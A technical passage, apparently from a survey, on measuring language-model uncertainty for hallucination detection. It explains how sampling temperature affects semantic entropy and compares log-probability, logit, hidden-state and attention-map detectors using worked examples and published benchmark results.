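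Keeping a separate answer has two practical benefits. The system can show it before the measurement samples are finished, and low-temperature text has fewer stray errors than text drawn at $T = 1$. When the answer falls outside the largest cluster, the system could abstain or switch to an answer from that cluster. The better choice depends on how often greedy decoding is right when most samples are wrong.

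### Right answers that no sample gives

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence from four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 problems from each of three benchmarks and sampled six answers to each problem. Depending on the model, all six answers were wrong for 5% to 8% of the grade-school mathematics problems and 29% to 44% of the competition problems.

Greedy decoding solved a few problems that every sample got wrong. One problem asks how many ways someone can arrange five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange around a circular table without putting the green ones next to each other. Qwen-2.5-3B got the right answer, 588, with greedy decoding, but all six of its samples were wrong. A system that required the shown answer to match at least one sample would have rejected this correct answer.

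On the two mathematics benchmarks, greedy decoding solved at most 6% of the problems that all six samples missed. That is no more than about 26 of every 1,000 problems, even for the model that missed the most. A seventh sample would probably have solved some of them too, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will miss it in all six samples 53% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe a single greedy run as closer to another sample than to a separate method.

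Their headline result is larger, with six deterministic runs solving 10.3% to 22.9% of the missed mathematics problems, but five of those runs overwrote part of the model's internal activations. Zhou and colleagues stress that this is a diagnostic and not a decoding method, so the result is weak evidence of what greedy decoding does for an ordinary user. The 6% figure matters more for the two-setting procedure. It suggests that a greedy answer that matches none of the samples is suspect but not certainly wrong.

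### Fitting the measurement temperature

Lamb and colleagues learn a single measurement temperature $\tau$ from a calibration set of questions with reference answers, rather than guessing it. They aim for calibration as well as discrimination. A score of 0.8 for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers are right, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Scores of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one have an AUROC of 1 but are badly calibrated.

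One of their two objectives is the negative log-likelihood of the reference tokens. With logits $z_j$, reference token $y$ and $b = 1/\tau$, the loss at one step and its derivative are

$$L = -b z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{b z_j}, \qquad \frac{dL}{db} = \mathbb{E}_q[z] - z_y$$

where $q$ is the distribution at temperature $\tau$. At the best temperature, the logits of the reference tokens are on average as high as the model's own distribution would predict. If they are lower, the model has been too confident and the fitted temperature rises.

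Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model always gives its leading answer a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, but the leading answer is right only 75% of the time. The odds should then be three to one instead of nine to one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the fitted temperature is 2.

| Measurement temperature | Probability of the leading answer | Chance that ten samples agree |
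|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 2 (fitted) | 75% | 6% |

An underconfident model, which gives 0.75 to answers that are right 90% of the time, would instead get a fitted temperature of 0.5. So sharpening the measurement samples is justified only when graded answers show that the model is underconfident. Lamb and colleagues note that calibration often gets worse after training on human feedback, so developers cannot assume that $T = 1$ is right for an instruction-tuned model.

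Their other objective, selective smoothing, rewards confidence when the model's top token matches the reference. Otherwise, the loss pushes the distribution towards uniform, without requiring the reference token to gain probability. A weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

Lamb and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed seven confidence measures from the semantic clusters. According to their project page, the questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and the fixed temperatures for comparison were 0.5 and 1.0. The fitted temperature consistently improved calibration and discrimination over these fixed temperatures, and it also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy.

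A single temperature also did better than two more flexible methods. Platt scaling learns a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which can change how the tokens rank by probability. Adaptive Temperature Scaling, which is unrelated to the adaptive-temperature decoder discussed earlier, trains a small network to predict a temperature for each position in the text. Lamb and colleagues argue that fitting each position separately wastes flexibility on filler words, which are common in the training text but carry little meaning, whereas one global temperature has to reflect the answer as a whole.

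These are short factual answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the best temperature for long reasoning could be quite different. Fitting also requires reference answers to questions like those the system will receive. Without them, mixing temperatures is safer. Fitting, like any change of temperature, cannot detect a confident error that looks exactly like a confident right answer.

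### Searching for different meanings

Raising the temperature produces new wordings and nonsense as well as new meanings. Some methods look for different meanings directly. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) starts from one finished answer and searches for the word whose replacement would most change its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes nothing important.

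To find such words, the method gives an entailment classifier the answer twice and computes which token changes would move the classifier's output from entailment to contradiction. Each possible replacement gets three scores, for how much the original token matters to the meaning, how well the new token would shift the output towards contradiction, and how probable the language model considers the new token. The method averages the scores, makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards the rest of the answer after it and has the language model write a new ending. To generate the next alternative, it uses the next replacement in the ranking.

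This method suits the two-setting procedure because the search can start from the answer that the user sees. But the resulting answers are no longer a fair sample, because the method forces alternatives into the set regardless of how probable they are under the model. The table shows the effect of including each distinct answer once, with equal weight.

| Model's probabilities | True entropy (nats) | Entropy of forced answers, uncorrected |
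|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 1.099 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.693 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.693 |

The uncorrected entropy is too high in every row. It is also the same for the last two questions, although the model is far more certain about one of them. Forced diversity can therefore remove the differences between questions' scores, as sharpening does, but it makes all the scores too high instead of too low.

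Importance sampling corrects for this. If $p$ is the model's own distribution and $q$ the one that produced the samples, each sample $y^n$ gets a weight, and the probability of a cluster $C$ is estimated as

$$P(C) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y^n \in C]\,\frac{p(y^n)}{q(y^n)}$$

Under Aichberger and colleagues' assumptions, the weight is the probability of the token that the method inserted. An alternative whose inserted token had a one-in-a-thousand probability counts for a thousandth as much as one whose inserted token was certain. In the table, weighting each answer by the model's probability for it recovers the true entropy.

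The same formula shows why reweighting sharpened samples isn't enough. At $T = 0.2$, there is a 73% chance that all ten samples on the Sotorasib question are G12D, in which case reweighting can't recover any other answer. If exactly one sample is G12C, it gets 16 times the weight of each G12D sample, and the estimate for G12C jumps from zero to 64%, when the true value is 30%. Importance sampling works best when the sampling distribution covers every answer that is plausible under the model. The search for different meanings is meant to provide that coverage, which sharpening prevents.

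Aichberger and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, grading an answer from beam search and using ten answers to measure uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with sentence-length answers, their method raised AUROC by an average of 0.074 over ordinary sampling at a tuned temperature with the same entropy estimator. The gain was only 0.007 on TriviaQA, and there was none on CoQA. The method still produced 74% more clusters of meaning on CoQA after ten answers, so extra clusters do not guarantee better detection.

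The estimator mattered more than the search on TruthfulQA. With ordinary samples, replacing the original 2023 estimator of semantic entropy with one that weights each cluster by its estimated probability raised AUROC from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90. The search also needs no temperature tuning, and it took 15% to 33% less computation than ordinary sampling because each alternative reuses the start of the first answer.

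### Steering each sample away from the last

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, apply the pressure for new meanings during generation. Their sampler lowers the log-probability of any token that would make the unfinished answer resemble an earlier one:

$$\ln q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s) + \text{constant}$$

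Here $S$ is the set of finished answers and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The similarity $E$ is a classifier's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. Ordinary classifiers are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho retrained about 0.3% of one classifier's parameters on texts cut off at random points. The sampler adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, because a weak penalty allows repetition and a strong one produces unnatural text.

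Suppose the first answer about Sotorasib was G12D, $\lambda = 2$, and similarity is 1 for a second G12D and 0 for anything else. The probabilities of G12D, G12C and G12V for the second answer change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21, so the chance of a new meaning rises from 40% to 83%. If the second answer is G12C, it gets a weight of $0.3/0.62$, or 0.48, while the first answer, drawn without a penalty, keeps a weight of 1. G12D and G12C then have 68% and 32% of the total weight, close to the two-to-one ratio of their original probabilities in the model.

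Park and Cho measured the AUROC of semantic entropy with 16 samples and applied the same correction to every sampling method they compared. These results are for the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 8B.

| Questions | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | Token replacement (Aichberger and colleagues) | Diversity-steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
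| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Steering did better than sampling at $T = 1$ in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. That consistency is more persuasive than any single row, because the standard deviations in this table are between 0.02 and 0.07 and several of the differences could be noise. The comparison with token replacement is less certain still, because Park and Cho wrote their own version of that method and suspect that a simplification weakened it. Raising the temperature to $T = 2$ for more variety helped on CoQA but did serious harm on TriviaQA and AmbigQA.

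Uneven weights make some samples count for very little. The effective sample size, which measures this loss, stayed above 40% of the actual number, so the 16 samples were equivalent to more than six ordinary ones. Time is a larger problem, because each answer has to wait for the previous ones, whereas ordinary samples can be generated in parallel. The classifier must also compare candidate tokens with every earlier answer. With ten candidates per step, the sixteenth answer would need 300 entailment checks for each token without shortcuts in the software.

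Both methods also need the model's token probabilities and control over its decoding. When the model is confidently wrong, an alternative with almost no probability under the model counts for almost nothing, even if the sampler has found it, because the weights are working as intended.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates varied solutions by branching where a model's next-token distribution is most spread out. The decoder samples normally until the token entropy exceeds the 80th percentile. It then checks whether the most likely next token draws strongly on some earlier part of the text, which is meant to exclude uncertainty about words such as "the". If it does, the decoder continues separately from each of the few most likely tokens. This produces a tree with up to 20 leaves, each a complete solution. Entropy-minimising decoders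 also intervene at high-entropy tokens, but they do so to remove the alternatives.

The tree is fairly good at finding right answers. Wei and colleagues compared it with 20 independent samples for three Qwen2.5 models on seven benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if any of the 20 solutions was right. The tree solved more problems in 15 of the 21 comparisons, the same number in four and fewer in two. The largest gain, from seven problems solved to eleven, was on a competition set of only 30.

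Its effect on uncertainty estimates was smaller and less consistent. Wei and colleagues computed the entropy of the final answers both over the leaves of the tree and over ordinary samples. In twelve comparisons on four of the benchmarks, entropy over the tree had the higher AUROC in eight, tied in one and had the lower AUROC in three, with an average gain of 0.007. For the 32-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.649 to 0.684 on one set of graduate-level science questions but fell from 0.672 to 0.636 on a larger version of the same set.

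Differences in probability between branches may explain part of this. Wei and colleagues use the same entropy formula for the leaves as for ordinary samples. If every leaf counts equally, a two-way branch between tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 is treated as an even split, and so is one between 0.5 and 0.05. The threshold limits the error, because the decoder never branches where the model is nearly certain. Importance weights might help here too, and the decoder already computes the probabilities they require.

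In the same experiment, semantic entropy on long solutions scored between 0.48 and 0.66, while plain entropy over the extracted final answers scored up to 0.86 on ordinary samples. Two solutions can reach the same number by different routes, so comparing whole texts also picks up many differences that don't matter.

### When users cannot set the temperature

All of these methods require some control over the decoder. If a service fixes its sampling settings, a user can still ask the same question several times, cluster the replies and compute frequency-based semantic entropy, which needs only text. If the fixed setting is close to plain sampling at $T = 1$, the user loses only the option of showing a sharper answer.

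If the setting is unknown, a user can check on graded questions whether agreement is informative. In the example service, when all ten samples agreed, the answer was wrong 5% of the time at $T = 1$ and 16.5% of the time at $T = 0.2$. The second rate is barely below the 19% error rate for all questions. A user who found such a small difference would know not to rely on agreement, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a hidden low temperature or the model's own overconfidence.

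Rephrasing the question can produce different answers even when decoding is deterministic. Suppose G12D is the likeliest answer under three phrasings of the Sotorasib question and G12C under two others. At temperature 0, repeating any one phrasing gives the same answer every time, but asking each phrasing once gives a three-to-two split, with an entropy of 0.673 nats. Rephrasing can also expose some errors that resampling at $T = 1$ would miss, since the model's probabilities change with the prompt.

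The biography experiment comes closest to testing this. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer six different questions about each of 150 claims, 45 of which were false, and sampled three answers to each question. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. A sharpened decoder might make the three answers to a question identical, but they could still contradict the original claim. Because the experiment combined varied questions with repeated sampling, it does not show how much the varied questions contributed. Farquhar and colleagues name rephrasing as a possible extension of their method, and Park and Cho suggest averaging over paraphrased prompts in future work.

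New wording can also create false alarms. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a different introduction turned some right answers into wrong ones. A paraphrase can change the question too. A model might answer "KRAS" to "What does Sotorasib target?" and "G12C" to "Which mutation does Sotorasib target?", and a strict clustering rule would count these two correct answers as a disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues found that badly targeted questions were the main source of errors in their biography procedure, so anyone using paraphrases should check a sample of them by hand.

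## Which uncertainty signals do not need samples to disagree?

Before choosing each token, a model computes a probability for every alternative. A detector that reads these probabilities can pick up uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. At $T = 0.1$, ten samples on the Sotorasib question would almost certainly all be G12D, but the probabilities for any one of them could still show that the model gave G12C a 30% chance, provided the software records them before applying the temperature.

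### Raw and processed log-probabilities

An inference engine, the software that runs a model and generates text, can record log-probabilities before or after it applies temperature and truncation. Raw log-probabilities are computed directly from the model's logits, while processed ones describe the distribution that the decoder samples from. For the Sotorasib split at $T = 0.1$ without truncation, the two differ greatly.

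| Answer | Raw log-probability | Raw probability | Processed log-probability | Processed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G12D | −0.511 | 60% | −0.001 | 99.9% |
| G12C | −1.204 | 30% | −6.93 | 0.1% |
| G12V | −2.303 | 10% | −17.9 | under 0.00001% |

The entropy is 0.898 nats when calculated from the raw values and 0.008 nats from the processed ones. Anyone who knows the temperature can undo the sharpening in the processed values, but ten samples are too few to undo it from samples alone. Truncation would make the sharpening impossible to undo here, because top-p at 0.9 leaves only G12D, with a log-probability of zero.

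The current version of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, returns raw log-probabilities by default, before temperature scaling or penalties. Developers can change a setting to get processed values, which reflect temperature, top-k and top-p, and two other modes return logits. Because vLLM records the raw values before any logit processor runs, an entropy-minimising decoder such as EM-INF should not change how they are computed from the model's logits, provided the developer installs it as a logit processor.

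OpenAI's documentation is less explicit. *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but its descriptions of these options don't specify whether temperature has already been applied. Moslonka and colleagues state that the values typically come from the raw logits, and OpenAI's example code suggests the same. The guide containing that code recommends log-probabilities for assessing a model's confidence, and its helper function uses a temperature of 0 by default. If temperature had already been applied, the chosen token would always have a probability of 1 at that setting, and the recommendation would make little sense.

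A developer can check whether log-probabilities are raw or processed by requesting the first token's log-probabilities for the same prompt at two temperatures. Raw values should match, while processed values would show gaps between tokens twice as large at $T = 0.5$ as at $T = 1$. The check takes several calls because the reported probabilities can vary noticeably from one call to the next, as a developer's blog post, *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, points out. It also helps to compare the probabilities with how often each token appears. In a forum post, *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user described a model that almost always answered "8" although the API gave "7" a much higher probability. This is one unexplained report, but no ordinary temperature setting would produce such a reversal.

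Some models return no log-probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model supports log-probabilities, temperature and top-p only when its reasoning effort is "none". Requests that use these parameters at any other effort setting, or with older models such as GPT-5, return an error. OpenAI lists "none" as available for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule for GPT-5.4 still holds, a developer using Astra can neither read token probabilities nor raise the temperature of the samples used to measure uncertainty.

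### Probabilities along one path

Sharpening doesn't change the model's raw probabilities at each step, but those probabilities depend on the earlier text, which the sharpened decoder chose. Suppose the model explains its answer before giving it. It assigns probability 0.6 to writing that sotorasib binds to an aspartate and 0.4 to writing that it binds to a cysteine. After "aspartate" it gives G12D with probability 0.99, and after "cysteine" it gives G12C with probability 0.99. At $T = 0.1$, the decoder writes "aspartate" 98% of the time. The raw entropy at the final answer is then only 0.056 nats, because the model is nearly certain of G12D once it has written "aspartate".

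The uncertainty is still visible one step earlier, where the entropy is 0.673 nats. A detector has to use the entropy at that step, but it can't easily distinguish this choice from a harmless choice of wording. If the model is evenly split between starting with "Sotorasib targets" and "The target of Sotorasib is", the entropy at the start is 0.693 nats, slightly more than at the choice that determines whether the answer is right. Semantic clustering was designed to remove this variation in wording, and token probabilities from a single answer reintroduce it.

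Averaging entropy over the whole answer can also make long answers look more certain merely because they contain more predictable words. If the two steps on the aspartate path are the only uncertain tokens in a 40-token explanation, the average entropy is 0.018 nats. In a five-token answer with the same two uncertain steps, it would be 0.146 nats.

### A detector that reads one answer

Moslonka and colleagues tested how far these probabilities can go without repeated sampling. Their basic score, the entropy production rate (EPR), is the average token entropy over an answer, computed from the $K$ likeliest tokens at each step. For an answer of $L$ tokens, with $p_{k,j}$ the raw probability of the token ranked $k$ at step $j$,

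$$s_{k,j} = -p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}, \qquad \text{EPR} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

Using only the most likely tokens loses little. Across 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the median combined probability of all tokens outside the top ten was below 0.0001, and detection improved little beyond about eight to ten tokens per step.

Their second score, weighted EPR, learns from graded answers how much each rank should count. It also includes the largest contribution at each rank, so that a single uncertain step isn't lost in the average:

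$$\text{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{\beta_k}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{k,j} + \gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}\Big)$$

With $K = 15$, logistic regression fits 31 weights to a set of answers marked right or wrong. In the aspartate example, taking the maximum preserves the doubt that averaging dilutes, but a large maximum could just as well come from the opening words.

Moslonka and colleagues generated answers at temperature 1 with top-k truncation at 50, using four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators agreed with 95.7% of the 1,333 grades they checked. The comparison included a text-similarity variant of SelfCheckGPT with ten samples and HalluDetect, an earlier single-answer detector trained on token probabilities. The supervised detectors were trained only on TriviaQA. The table averages the published AUROCs over the four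 models.

| Task | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | HalluDetect | Weighted EPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Financial report, missing context | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.869 |

Plain EPR, which needs no training and only one answer, did slightly better on average across the two question sets than SelfCheckGPT did with ten samples. But with the Mistral model on TriviaQA, EPR scored 0.746 against SelfCheckGPT's 0.790. The experiment left out semantic entropy, so it doesn't show that token entropies beat the best sampling-based method.

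In the financial task, the models answered 50 questions about one annual report, with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to identify the answers written without those pages, which is a different problem from finding wrong answers. Without the source, a model will usually spread probability across several possible figures, which probably explains why token entropy did so well here. The exact scores mean little with so few questions from a single report.

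In a brief check on Falcon-3-10B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than one point. This is expected with raw log-probabilities, and it is the most direct evidence that the signal still works under mild sharpening. But the check covers only one model, and 0.6 is well above the temperatures at which repeated samples become nearly identical. Nobody has yet reported the same test at 0.1.

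The method computes a score in about 80 microseconds once the answer exists, while SelfCheckGPT needed at least ten seconds. Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that the method flags uncertainty over wording, especially near the start of an answer, and misses errors the model generates with low entropy. They tested only short factual answers, so the dilution problem could be worse in long reasoning.

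### Keeping the samples and adding another signal

Other methods still sample several answers but also use what the model computed while writing them. Semantic Energy is aimed at the single-cluster case. It groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but it replaces probabilities with the logits of the chosen tokens. In simplified form, the energy of an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ is

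$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} z_t(y_t)$$

where $z_t(y_t)$ is the logit of the token chosen at step $t$. Higher logits mean lower energy, which the method treats as greater confidence.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so they discard the logits' overall size. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with logits of 8 and 6. Suppose ten answers to one question all agree and have an average logit of 20, while ten answers to another also agree but have an average logit of 8. Semantic entropy is zero for both questions, but their energies (the negatives of the average logits) are −20 and −8, so the second question counts as less certain.

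Only experiments can show whether the overall level of a model's logits is related to its errors. Standard training doesn't directly fix this level, because it rewards a model for the probabilities it gives to the right tokens, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. The level may still be informative in practice, for example if familiar questions produce stronger internal signals, but it could also vary with the topic or the wording.

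Semantic Energy needs logits, because normalizing them into log-probabilities removes an additive constant that the method uses. A developer can get logits from vLLM by changing `logprobs_mode`, but not from an API that returns only log-probabilities. When sharpening makes all ten samples identical, their energies are identical too, so nine of them add no information.

CoCoA multiplies a measure of the model's doubt about one answer by the average dissimilarity between that answer and the samples:

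$$U(y) = u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, and $u(y)$ can be the answer's negative log-probability. For the answer G12D, $u$ is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$. If four of ten measurement samples disagree completely, the score is $0.511 \times 0.4 = 0.204$. For a question where the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and 5% of the samples disagree, as expected, the score is $0.051 \times 0.05 = 0.003$. The first score is about 80 times the second, a larger ratio than either part gives alone.

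At $T = 0.1$ the same formula usually gives zero for both, because all ten samples match the answer and their average dissimilarity is zero. Multiplying by zero discards the 0.511 from the raw probability, so CoCoA combines two signals but isn't robust to losing one of them. Adding the two parts would keep the probability signal, and so would drawing the measurement samples separately at a higher temperature. If the samples differ slightly in wording, a graded similarity would also leave a small positive value, but that value would depend more on phrasing than on doubt about the mutation.

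### Predicting entropy from hidden states

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe needs only one generation per question. It is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. To train it, a developer samples several answers to each of many questions, computes the semantic entropy of each set of answers, and fits the probe to predict whether that entropy is high or low. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, because the training targets come from semantic entropy.

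Temperature matters when the developer creates those targets. In the earlier example with two kinds of question, ten samples at $T = 1$ disagree far more often on questions the model answers wrongly, so the probe has a clear difference to learn. At $T = 0.1$, almost every question has zero entropy, and a probe trained on these targets could score well by predicting low entropy every time.

A developer who trains a probe on samples at $T = 1$ can still sharpen the answers shown to users. If the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, decoding can't affect its input, so the score for a given question is the same at every temperature. If it reads a state near the end of the answer, its input depends on which tokens were sampled.

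Even for the probe that reads only the question, the AUROC can change if the graded answers change. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has a further weakness. When a model repeats the same error at $T = 1$, semantic entropy is low, so even a perfectly trained probe would assign the error low uncertainty.

### Attention maps and temperature

Other probes learn directly from graded answers. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built one that takes attention maps as input. These are tables of weights that determine how much each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. Each of a model's many attention heads produces its own table, in which each token's weights sum to 1.

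Binkowski and colleagues treat each table as a network in which tokens are linked by attention. For token $i$ they compute the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens, and subtract the attention it pays to itself:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T_n - i + 1}\sum_{u=i}^{T_n} a_{ui} - a_{ii}$$

where $a_{ui}$ is the attention that token $u$ pays to token $i$ and $T_n$ is the number of tokens. If the second of three tokens puts 0.7 of its attention on itself and receives 0.5 from the third, the average is 0.6 and the result is −0.1. These values are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The method collects the largest ones from every head and layer, compresses them to 512 numbers, and trains a logistic regression to separate right answers from wrong ones.

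This calculation does not use the decoder's temperature, but on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, detection AUROC still rose with temperature for this method and for two other attention-based probes. Higher temperatures usually produce more wrong answers, so Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested each probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeating the selection ten times.

The gain is less uniform across the other question sets, where they compared temperatures of 0.1 and 1 in single runs without balancing.

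| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, $T = 0.1$ | Llama-3.1-8B, $T = 1$ | Llama-3.2-3B, $T = 0.1$ | Llama-3.2-3B, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.812 |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.828 |
| Natural Questions | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.693 |
| SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.787 |

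The AUROC was higher at $T = 1$ in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by a small margin. The largest change was a fall of 0.086 for the smaller model on Natural Questions. Binkowski and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but these figures don't support that.

They suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may differ from those at low ones. This could raise the AUROC without making the detector any better at finding the original errors. For example, suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 1,000 questions, and that answer is right on 800 of them and wrong on 200. On the 200, the remaining 0.05 goes to the right answer. A detector scores each answer by its raw probability. With greedy decoding, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. At $T = 1$, the decoder picks an unlikely wrong answer on about 40 of the 800 questions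 and the right answer on about 10 of the 200. The 40 new errors have low scores, so the AUROC rises to 0.58. But the system now makes 230 errors instead of 200, and the detector still can't distinguish the 190 original errors that remain from right answers with the same score.

The same thing can happen with any detector that takes the answer as input, including one that uses attention maps, although these may contain information that the token probabilities in the example don't. The decoder selects the text, and the text determines the later hidden states and attention maps, as well as whether the answer is wrong. Access to a model's internal states therefore doesn't make a detector independent of decoding. Binkowski and colleagues trained a new probe for each temperature, so they didn't test what happens when a developer trains on answers at $T = 1$ and then deploys at 0.1. Until someone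 tests that, training and calibrating at the deployed settings is safer.

### Access, cost and confident errors

The table compares what each method needs. "Graded answers" means examples that a person or another model has marked right or wrong, not counting those needed to set a threshold.

| Method | Access | Generations per question | Graded answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | Raw log-probabilities | One | No | Misses them |
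| Weighted EPR | Raw log-probabilities | One | Yes | Misses most |
| Semantic Energy | Raw logits | Several | No | Might catch some if their logits are lower |
| CoCoA | Log-probabilities and text | Several | No | Misses them when all samples match |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | One, after training on several | No | Misses most |
| Attention-spectrum probe | Attention maps | One | Yes | Might catch some |

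EPR is the obvious first choice for a developer who can get raw log-probabilities. It adds almost no computation and doesn't depend on samples disagreeing, so it can run alongside an existing detector. It would flag the Sotorasib answer at $T = 0.1$, where semantic entropy would usually be zero.

Confident errors are harder to detect. Probes trained on graded answers have the best prospects, since they can learn any difference in the model's internal states that accompanies wrong answers. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence for this, as even their detector that used only the answering model's internal states did far better than chance on self-consistent errors. Binkowski and colleagues didn't report separate results for these errors.

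Probes can also learn differences that hold only for the questions they were trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B at $T = 1$, an attention-spectrum probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.818 on Natural Questions, close to the 0.827 of a probe trained on that set. On CoQA it scored 0.702, compared with 0.830 for a probe trained on CoQA, and on TruthfulQA it scored 0.522, barely better than guessing.
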